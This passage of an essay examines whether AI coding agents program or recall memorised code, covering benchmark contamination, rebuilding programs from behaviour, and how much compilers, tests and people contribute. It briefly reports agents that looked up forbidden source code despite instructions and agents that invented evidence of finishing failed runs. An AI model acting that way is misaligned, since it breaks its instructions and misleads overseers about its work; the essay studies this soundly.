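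The book has about 80,000 words and is roughly a tenth as long as Carlini's compiler in tokens. The longest passage from Claude had 6,658 matching words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced one of 9,070. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, reproduced the whole novel almost exactly when prompted with its first line. So length and coherence alone can't rule out copying.

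*Harry Potter* is an extreme case, however. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than 94% of the text for only four books, *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their attempts recovered 10% or less, even though they had mostly picked books that Llama was already known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue its opening. The texts that models store at length seem to be famous, and only a minority of code is famous in this way.

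The measure also misses looser kinds of copying. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, the score was zero, even though the model had written a scene in which the book's characters met the same enemies in the same snowy wood. A search for matching text would not detect this kind of copying, and Jones's search for the C compiler's comments has the same weakness.

### Recall of benchmark answers

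Evidence that models have stored code comes from SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a report of a real bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood at the time. The model succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. The human programmers' fixes are public because the projects are.

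In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen the answers. To check whether models had seen the answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix to how Django, a popular web framework, checks usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

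One task shows how recall can turn a failure into a pass. The hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. A programmer working from the description alone would have had no reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2 passed after writing in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had thought them almost impossible.

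*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes similar signs in earlier research. In one study, models could recall the correct file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. In another, the solution to about a third of the successful fixes was already in the bug report or its comments, so the models were copying from the request rather than from memory.

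*Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on text to which test questions had been deliberately added. On WinoGrande, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, learning one sentence didn't help the models with the other, which is what we would expect if they were only copying. But on a test about sentences with missing words, models trained on some of the questions got more than half of the others right, while ordinary models got almost none. Seeing test questions in training can evidently teach a model how to do the test as well as what to answer.

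Even if a model can recite a fix, it may not be reciting it when it solves the task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with human ones on two newer kinds of task, reorganising code and writing tests, and found little resemblance. That counts against word-for-word recall, though a model that remembered only the idea of a fix would also write it differently from the human version. The same source reports that Anthropic now looks for SWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 may have memorised and leaves them out of its main scores.

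The fixes in OpenAI's examples are a few lines long, far less to recite than a compiler, but reciting them was enough to make the benchmark unreliable. When a problem and its answer are both public, we can't tell from a pass alone whether the model worked out the fix or remembered it.

### The unfinished assembler and the Z80 emulator

In February 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, argued against the copying explanation. If models unpack stored code, Carlini's agents should have found the assembler especially easy, because an assembler mostly looks things up in published tables and there are open-source assemblers to copy. Yet the assembler was one of the parts the agents had not got working properly when Carlini published.

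This is a good argument against the idea that a model holds a complete copy of its training data, but a weaker one against the idea that it holds fragments. A partly memorized table of instruction codes would produce a buggy assembler, and the agents had also started on the assembler late. Antirez believed they would have succeeded with proper documentation, and set out to try this approach on a smaller project.

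Antirez chose an emulator for the Z80, a processor used in 1980s home computers such as the ZX Spectrum. An emulator is a program that imitates another machine. This one would read Z80 instructions and do what the processor would have done. In one session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gathered facts about the Z80 from the internet and wrote them into files. Antirez then deleted that session, in case it had come across source code. He gave a new session the files, a description of what he wanted, and some test programs. The new session had no internet access, and he gave it no further help.

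After 20 to 30 minutes the agent had written 1,200 lines of C, not counting comments and blank lines. The emulator passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, the standard test programs for Z80 emulators, which run the instructions on large numbers of inputs and compare the results with those of a real chip. The agent added one class of instructions at a time, ran the tests, printed intermediate values and fixed bugs. Antirez took this as a sign that it wasn't "uncompressing" a stored program. Afterwards he told fresh sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that the code was probably stolen and had them compare it with the major public emulators. They found no evidence of copying beyond patterns that any Z80 emulator must share.

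Deleting the first session removed any source code from the agent's notes, but not what the model had learned in training, which probably included Z80 emulators because they are a popular hobby project. antirez acknowledged that the experiment needs a control in which the agent does the same task without the documentation, but he hadn't found time to run it. If the agent did equally well, its memory would have been enough, and giving it the documentation would not help show where the code came from. If it did much worse, it must have been using what it read.

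Changing the documentation would be a stricter test. On a real Z80, instruction code 04 adds one to register B, and code 05 subtracts one. Someone could swap these and a few dozen other codes in the documentation, then alter the test programs to match. An agent that worked from the documentation would write an emulator for the altered processor, while one that worked from memory would still write one for the real Z80.

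### Programs in rare and new languages

Another way to remove code that a model could copy is to change the programming language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and asked models to solve them in five rarely used languages, including Brainfuck and Shakespeare. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, no model solved more than nine, even with the documentation in the prompt and five rounds of feedback from running its code, and none solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

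An earlier abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that high scores on ordinary benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The trouble with this conclusion is that the languages are hard as well as rare, and their inventors meant them to be. Brainfuck has eight commands and a row of memory cells. Adding one cell to the next, which in C is `b += a`, looks like this:

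```
[->+<]
```

It means "while this cell isn't zero, subtract one from it, move right, add one, and move back left." A good Python programmer who had to write a prime counter this way, without being able to test it properly, would probably fail too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages' strange design makes the tasks harder, and the version of their paper with the figures above makes a more limited claim about unfamiliar languages.

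The same team published the most informative reply in June 2026. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times. The researchers dropped one of the five languages because its programs ran too slowly. On the other four, GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. On Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the 80 problems to solving all of them.

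The agents often avoided writing the rare language by hand. In one case, Opus wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed. The Python program could give the memory cells names and reuse pieces of code, and so keep track of details that are easy to lose in a long string of symbols. Nobody had suggested this method to the agents. When Sharma and colleagues forbade it, scores fell sharply. GPT-5.4's results on the 80 Brainfuck problems, from both papers, were:

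| What GPT-5.4 was allowed to do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer once, with the documentation | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing the results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck by hand | 29 |
| Work as an agent, by any method | 79 |

The model did best when it got back to Python, the language it had seen most, which fits Sutskever's picture of a student who relies on what he has practised. But copying finished Brainfuck solutions can't explain its results, because there are so few to copy. The model had to work out how to express Python-like operations in Brainfuck, which amounts to writing a small compiler, and then use them on dozens of problems. Even when it wrote the Brainfuck by hand, the agent solved 29 problems.

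Weaker models had the same access to Python and mostly failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved four of the Brainfuck problems. Written advice to use generators didn't help it, and a library of ready-made generator parts raised its score only to seven. The same library raised the score of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64. The six models that Sharma and colleagues compared all did fairly well on SWE-bench Verified, where their scores were within seven percentage points of each other, but on the rare languages they were 88 points apart. So, as the sceptics say, a model can do well on familiar programming work while being almost unable to do unfamiliar work, but in 2026 this was no longer true of the best models.

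A newly invented language provides an even cleaner test, because a model can't have seen code written in it. In January 2026, Willison (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of NanoLang, a new language, and asked for a program to draw a fractal. The program didn't compile. Willison then let Claude Code read the project's examples and the compiler's error messages, and it produced a working version. This is a single case, and fractal programs are common in other languages, so the model may have translated a familiar one. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment with Cangjie, another recent language. Models that could consult the documentation and run their code did better than models given extra training on the language, though the tasks were basic.

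These experiments show that the best models can apply programming knowledge to a language that barely appeared in their training data. They provide less evidence about whether a model can devise an unfamiliar program, because the problems were standard.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

Larger tests withhold the source code instead of the language. An agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the program's manual, and must write a new program that behaves identically.

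Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR and released in full in June 2026, has 25 such programs, from a calendar utility to language interpreters. The agent has no internet access, but it can run the original program on any input and see the output. It can also see some of the tests, but Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of them, and a task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, including the hidden ones. An agent that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table would fail the hidden ones.

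Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI estimates that a person working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so the task remains unsolved under the strict rule, although Epoch AI treats them as near-perfect. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimated that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

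Most of these programs are open source, so the model's training data may include their source code even though it was hidden from the agent. Epoch AI therefore checked which programs the models seemed to have memorised. Agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that the models did seem to have memorised. If success came mainly from memory, the results should show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

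*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) set a similar task with 200 programs and reported much lower scores. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program, and the best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Differences between the two benchmarks probably explain much of the gap. ProgramBench showed the agents no tests, and Opus 4.7's work cost an average of $3.81 per program, about a sixty-sixth of what its work on gotree cost. The agents ended 98% of attempts themselves rather than running out of time, apparently without detecting how much was still wrong.

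The low scores are some evidence against the copying explanation. ProgramBench includes SQLite, FFmpeg and the interpreter for the web language PHP, which are among the best-known open-source programs. Models did best on small command-line tools and did not succeed on FFmpeg or PHP, so their success tracked a program's difficulty rather than its fame. However, famous programs also tend to be very long, so a model would have to remember more code to copy them.

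Yang and colleagues also tried to block copying by making the models use a different programming language from the original's. A model that relied on remembered source code should then do worse. The two Claude Opus models did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. These results are weak evidence either way, because a model can translate remembered code, as Lattner thought Claude had done with LLVM and GCC, and because the rule pushed many models towards Python, which may have suited them better.

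The models' code doesn't look like the original code. Among programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the typical one had 1,173 lines in three files, whereas the typical original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The models also wrote far fewer functions and made them longer. The result may well be worse code, but someone transcribing the original from memory would probably keep more of its structure.

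Models sometimes copy existing code when they can find it. In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to look up the source code. A panel of AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on about 20%, nearly always by finding the original code. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough. The ProgramBench instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) forbid specific shortcuts, including particular commands for downloading a project. A claim that an agent wrote a program from scratch is therefore weak evidence unless the agent had no access to the original.

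### Open problems in mathematics

All these tests use programs that people had already written or problems they had already solved. Researchers can also test models on mathematical problems with no known solution. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who tried Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gemini addressed 13 of them, five with solutions that seemed to be new.

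For the other eight, Gemini found an existing solution in the literature. So a problem is sometimes called "open" only because nobody has noticed the published answer, and a model whose training data included that answer could reproduce it. The five are evidence against copying only if nobody finds an earlier solution to them.

Even a new solution may rest on known techniques, as most human proofs do, so a sceptic can still call it recombination. The original objection was that models join familiar pieces in ways that need little understanding of how the pieces work. That objection is much weaker if joining them can answer a question that nobody had answered before, because recombining well enough is then a large part of having learned the task.

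New solutions of this kind would be evidence against the general claim that a language model can produce correct work, including code, only by following an existing example. They wouldn't show how much of an ordinary booking system comes from memory, since a model that can work without examples may still use them when they are available. We also can't infer much about reliability from five new solutions among 700 problems. And people who ask for software seldom describe what they want as exactly as a mathematical conjecture is stated.

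## How much of the success belongs to the compiler, the tests and the people?

GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems when it had to answer in one attempt, and 79 when it could run its programs and try again using any method. So when an agent produces a long working program, some of the credit may belong to the compiler that rejected some of its mistakes, the tests that exposed others, or the people who set up these tools.

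### Proposing and checking

In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhimin Zhao (2026) describes code generation as a division of labour between a model that searches for candidate programs by statistical pattern matching and an independent checker that confirms which ones are correct. On this view, models do well at code mainly because code provides unusually good feedback. A type error comes with a line number and a description of the mismatch, but a mistake in an essay produces no such message.

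Zhimin Zhao also argues, in the models' favour, that code allows fewer shortcuts than images do. An image classifier can recognise objects by their usual backgrounds, because nothing forces it to use the object's shape. But a program that merely resembles correct code will often break a rule about names or types, and the compiler will reject it. This argument applies only to rules that compilers enforce, which don't cover mistakes like the missing division by 10 in `mean_temp`.

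Compilers, tests and people can give a model feedback during training or while it writes a particular program. A model that needed feedback in training may still have learned to program, since people learn from correction too. Feedback while it writes the program matters more here, because the model may then be supplying only part of the skill.

### What retrying can do

Suppose a model has probability p of writing a correct program at each try, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct program when it sees one. Then k tries succeed at least once with probability

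1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct program on each of 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is more than 99.99%. Someone who sees only the accepted program can't tell whether the model gets such programs right 1% or 99% of the time.

DeepMind's AlphaCode entered programming contests by writing many programs for each problem and filtering out those that failed the example tests that came with the problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that fewer than 1% of its programs passed these tests. Filtering a million programs for one problem could still leave thousands, so the system grouped these and chose from the groups. Without filtering and grouping, the share of problems solved did not rise as the model wrote more programs. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reports that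 AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 contestants, near the middle of the field.

This method depends on automatic checking. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, found the right answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems at least once in 100 tries, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when the researchers picked an answer by majority vote or by another model's scores, the results stopped improving after about 100 tries.

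Retrying also does little for a model with almost no chance of success. If each try has a one-in-a-billion chance, 1,000 tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a success. Picking one program out of a million supplies at most about 20 bits of information, as much as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Even a short program involves many more choices than that, so AlphaCode's model must have made most of them correctly before any test ran.

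The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. The original Codex solved an average of 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try each. If it had had that same chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them with 100 tries each, but it solved 70.2%. Its chance must therefore have been close to zero on some problems.

Real tests sometimes accept wrong programs, which further limits how much retrying can help. Suppose 5% of a weak model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. Half the accepted programs will then be wrong, however many times the model tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a stronger model whose first attempt is right 60% of the time will always do better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that the best number of tries is often small.

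### Dividing a compiler into phases

In the Shape of Code post about Carlini's C compiler, Derek Jones calculated how much checking could help with a large program. The compiler has 351 files. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about one in 10^16. Jones then supposed that the compiler consists of 32 phases of 11 files each, and that someone tests each phase separately. The chance that all 11 files in a phase are right is 0.90^11, or about 31%. (The post prints 3.1%, but its next figure fits 31%.) With 13 tries, there is a 99% chance that at least one version of the phase is correct.

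The table extends the calculation to other success rates. The last column gives the average total number of tries if the model repeats each phase until that phase is right.

| Chance that each file is right | All 351 files right at once | One phase of 11 files right | Total tries for 32 phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.9% | 90% | 36 |
| 90% | 1 in 10^16 | 31% | 102 |
| 50% | less than 1 in 10^105 | 1 in 2,048 | 65,536 |

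If a model is right 90% of the time, testing each phase makes an otherwise hopeless project achievable in about a hundred tries. A model that is right only half the time needs more than 600 times as many, so testing helps much more when the model is already good.

The calculation assumes that somebody has divided the compiler into phases, specified what each must pass to the next, and written tests to check each phase. Jones guessed that people at Anthropic had written detailed specifications of this kind. But Carlini had named only a few design features, so the agents probably did much of the dividing themselves.

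### When repairs cause new faults

Agents usually repair a faulty program instead of starting again. A deliberately simple model shows why this can fail even with good tests. Suppose a program has E faults, and each repair removes one fault but adds b new ones on average. Repairing the original faults creates bE new ones, repairing those creates b²E, and so on. If b is below 1, the total number of repairs is

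E + bE + b²E + … = E / (1 − b)

If each repair introduces 0.1 new faults on average, a program with 1,000 faults needs about 1,111 repairs. At 0.9 new faults per repair, it needs 10,000. At 1 or more, the average number of faults never falls and the work never ends. A model that introduces slightly fewer faults per repair can therefore finish a project that its predecessor could not.

Carlini reports that near the end of the project the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. In this model's terms, b was rising as the compiler grew. He added stricter automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke working code. Such checks lower b, but an agent still has to find a repair that passes both the old tests and the new one.

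Earlier Claude models did worse on the same project, which also suggests that good tests aren't enough. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because Carlini may have improved the harness between models.

Other projects give a rough idea of b. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, agents wrote a program that draws web graphics. One version passed 39 test pages that an earlier version had failed, and failed 5 that the earlier version had passed. If each page counts as one fault, b was about 0.13. Codex's repairs to Carlini's compiler went better, since Regehr's random programs revealed no mistranslations afterwards.

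Feedback can also make a program worse. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that rewrites old business software in modern code. Corrections based on feedback raised its scores from zero to between 25% and 53.3% in three test scenarios. In two others, the corrections caused chains of new failures, and the scores fell from 75.8% to 12.1% and from 28.9% to zero. The average score across all eight scenarios was 23.8% without feedback and 23.0% with it.

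*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs. Most failed runs continued long after the agent had lost any chance of succeeding, and in 26% of them the agent invented evidence that it had finished the job.

### What people contributed

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would "solve the wrong problem". He also kept the tests' output short, and he let agents run a small sample of the tests because they would otherwise spend hours running them.

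Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents began compiling Linux. All 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes. He wrote a test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the harness could narrow the search by compiling some of the selected files with GCC instead. Repeatedly halving a set of 2,844 suspect files leaves a single file after at most 12 steps. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

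InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who said an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find workarounds when the agents got stuck. Carlini's account supports this. But GCC could only help the agents find the files their compiler had mistranslated. The agents still had to work out the cause and write the fix.

*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* describes the Genesis compiler, which agents wrote using a much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In about 123 hours, they produced a project of 248,989 lines, including 219,676 lines of Rust. The model charges came to $44.38, roughly 450 times less than Carlini's. People supplied the specification, outside test suites and limits on the agents' work, set milestones, and started each of the two main phases. They provided no compiler code and no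 plan for organising the files. Manager agents divided up the work and reviewed what other agents returned.

In Genesis, 929 of 1,015 agent sessions contributed changes that remained in the project's accepted history. AlphaCode, by contrast, threw away more than 99% of its programs. The Genesis figure doesn't mean that 92% of the code was right first time, because each agent could revise its work before submitting it and later agents could replace it. But it's hard to explain the figure as the result of a checker picking rare successes from many failures.

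It's less clear whether Genesis's low cost came from its harness or its model. The researchers ran the project once, and had planned but not run experiments that would vary how the agents were organised. They did swap models on another compiler, which agents running GLM 5.2 had written. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each separately extended the same copy of it, but their final test results aren't comparable because each version ended up with its own selection of tests.

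*Ginux*, an October 2026 report by Gregory Kurtzer of the software company CIQ, describes a larger role for people. Over eleven days, a coding agent wrote an operating-system kernel that could run some unmodified Linux programs and start much of the Rocky Linux 10 system. Kurtzer set the architecture, constraints, milestones and acceptance criteria, and decided when to stop. He calls the kernel a research prototype with narrow compatibility and no independent security audit. The result is good evidence that an agent can carry out an expert's plan for a kernel, but weaker evidence that it could have made the plan.

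People can also test a program too little. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, examined Axon, a compiler written entirely by an agent under a developer's supervision. The developer had checked it on only a small set of benchmarks, so the agent might have fitted the compiler to them. Rinard looked for signs of this and found none.

### Taking the feedback away

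Experiments that remove the feedback give a better idea of how much it contributes. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, asked seven models to translate C libraries into Rust, a language with a strict compiler. In one condition each model answered without feedback. In another, it saw the compiler's error messages and could revise its code up to 20 times. It never saw the results of the tests that decided whether its translation was correct. Three of the models did as follows:

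| Model | Compiles without feedback | Compiles with feedback | Correct without feedback | Correct with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.2% | 92.5% | 32.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 53.9% | 96.1% | 35.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.5% | 64.0% | 8.3% | 30.3% |

Feedback from the compiler nearly doubled Opus's success rate. With or without it, about 66% of the Opus translations that compiled were correct, so the extra translations that compiled thanks to the feedback were about as likely to be correct as the others. The compiler helped Opus obey Rust's rules, but Opus had to get the program's behaviour right without help from tests.

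The small Qwen model gained even more in relative terms, but with feedback it still did slightly worse than Opus did without it. On another task, which required recently changed library functions, feedback raised Qwen's score from 10.0% to 48.3%, above the 43.3% that Opus scored without feedback. Error messages were especially useful there because they could reveal changes missing from a model's training data.

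Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found that stopping agents from running tests had almost no effect on how many tasks they solved. They gave three agents 200 bug-fixing tasks in Python projects. Without running the projects' code, Claude Code and Codex solved 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They could still read and edit files as often as they liked. When the researchers blocked the test commands for Claude Code on 100 of the tasks, it solved 63 instead of 67.

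Differences between the tasks help reconcile these results. An agent that fixes a bug starts with a program that mostly works, and in 54% to 66% of cases Claude Code and Codex needed only one edit. A model translating a library has to write whole files that satisfy a strict compiler. Lin and colleagues also used SWE-bench, whose answers some models have memorised. They found that 24% of Claude Code's fixes and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without running code. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but the models may still have remembered the idea of a fix.

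Feedback helps less when the language is unfamiliar to the model. The tasks in *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) use AgentScript, a language for building customer-service chatbots that is absent from public collections of code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs that compiled on 38% of tasks when it had one attempt, and on 64% when it could compile, run and revise them. It could also run the tests that decided its score, but its programs passed all of them on only 33% of tasks. No model passed all the tests for any chatbot it had to write from scratch in one go.

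In the same experiment, the researchers rewrote one part of Opus's instructions and left its tools unchanged. The share of tasks on which it passed all the tests rose from 14% to 37%. With the new instructions and a compiler, 98% of its programs compiled, but most still failed at least one test.

### Changing the model or the harness

Researchers can also divide the credit by swapping one part of the system and keeping the rest the same. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses, without internet access, on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks that their setup could run. The weakest model solved between 10 and 15 tasks, depending on the harness and the run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38.

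Some results change by chance when an agent repeats a task, so Liu and Han also reran the same models in the same harnesses. Typically, 13% of the results switched between success and failure. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Separately, they removed Claude Code's shell, which it uses to run tests and other commands. Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual score.

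This experiment compares three well-made harnesses, so it can't show that harnesses don't matter. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model only 20,480 tokens of working space, which long test outputs can quickly fill. A harness that shortened old outputs and responded when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Liu and Han cite a larger effect, in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A poor harness can evidently hide much of what a model can do, but among good harnesses, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness.

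### Human programmers use compilers too

The obvious reply to the objection is that human programmers also rely on compilers and tests, and we still say they have learned to program. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues note that error messages have long helped both beginners and professionals. Nobody expects a person to write 100,000 lines without compiling them, and few people could make fewer than 7 fatal errors per 10 million tokens, the rate that a flawless single pass would require.

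This reply works better for some systems than for others. AlphaCode worked rather like a person who submits a million programs and lets a computer pick one, and such a person would not impress anybody as a programmer. An agent that reads an error message, finds the cause and changes the right line is doing what programmers do. The message helps only if the agent can use it, and using it is part of programming skill.

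Human programmers also decide what to test, and this comparison is less favourable to the agents. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 81% to 100% of the failed fixes from Claude Code and Codex had passed the checks the agents chose to run.

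## What compiling and passing tests do not show

The checks that people write for agents also miss mistakes, and how much they miss depends on the kind of check. Some very long programs have failed even the most basic check, which is whether the code compiles.

### A browser of a million lines

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, announced in January 2026 that its agents had been building a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they had produced over a million lines of code in close to a week. The post included a video and a link to the code but no build instructions, and Lin never stated in it that the browser worked.

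Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the compiler rejected the code with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. Cursor then added build instructions. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reported that after following them, the browser opened and displayed real pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, though a huge plus sign appeared near the search button.

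Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had deliberately let agents commit code with small errors. When every commit had to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with one another. After Cursor relaxed the rule, agents soon fixed each other's errors, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin added that such a system still needs a clean copy of the code, which an agent regularly updates and tidies before release.

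This account is compatible with what embedding-shapes found, because with hundreds of agents at work, there may rarely be a moment when every error has been fixed. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by the time of the interview in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, most of them from a single week's run. At that rate, 100 commits take about half an hour, so the lack of a clean one among them doesn't show that the browser had never compiled. But Cursor hadn't pointed to a version that did, so readers of the announcement had only a video as evidence for step 3 of the argument from output.

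The browser that Willison ran was neither complete nor entirely the agents' own work. The agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because they hadn't finished the part that runs it. They had also used existing libraries, including one that calculates some page layouts. Lin said they used libraries because the instructions hadn't specified what they must write themselves, and that Cursor never intended the browser for real use.

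Embedding-shapes then guided a single Codex agent in writing another browser. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, used no outside Rust libraries, and produced a program that displayed web pages. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers have different features, so the ratio doesn't measure waste, but the number of lines is clearly a poor guide to how much a program does, and unneeded lines are not evidence of skill.

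### What a passed test can show

A passed test shows only that a program works on the input tried. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that, by Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it is correct on all inputs. They suggest asking instead how often a program fails on typical inputs.

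Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of the inputs its users will give it, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After n passes, 3/n is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 passes, the bound is 1%. After eight, roughly what HumanEval has per problem, the exact formula gives 31%. Regehr's repaired compiler passed about 200,000 new tests from each generator, which gives a bound of about 1 in 67,000.

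The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a tester tries the faulty `largest` function on lists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The function fails only if all ten are negative, which happens about once in 1,024 lists, so it has a 75% chance of passing 300 tests. The tester would be right to conclude that it fails on fewer than 1% of such lists. But it would fail every time at a weather station in a Siberian January, when all the temperatures are negative. A tester who thought of negative temperatures could find the bug with one test, so a few well-chosen tests can reveal more than hundreds of random ones.

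The calculation also assumes that nobody has used the tests to repair the program. An agent that edits a program until it passes 300 known tests might do so by handling each case separately, and the 300 passes would then put no limit on how often the program fails on other inputs. Regehr avoided this problem by generating new test programs after the repairs.

Testing also requires knowing the right answers. Valentin and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by having a model write several programs for the same task and comparing their outputs. If two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the chance of a disagreement on a random input is at most twice the chance of an error. On two benchmarks of short functions, this method detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model had written faulty programs. It can't detect a mistake that all the programs share, such as starting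 `best` at 0.

### Stronger tests and lower scores

HumanEval's tests missed many faults. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average number of tests per problem from under ten to 764. They used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, produced many variations of them automatically, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution.

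One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that doesn't preserve order. A small set has eight slots, and Python normally places a whole number by its remainder when divided by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, and the program passed the original tests. But 8 has remainder 0, so 1, 6 and 8 come out as 8, 1, 6, which made the program fail a new test.

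Adding tests to HumanEval lowered pass@k across 26 models by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. The added tests also changed the ranking, putting two openly available models ahead of ChatGPT. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

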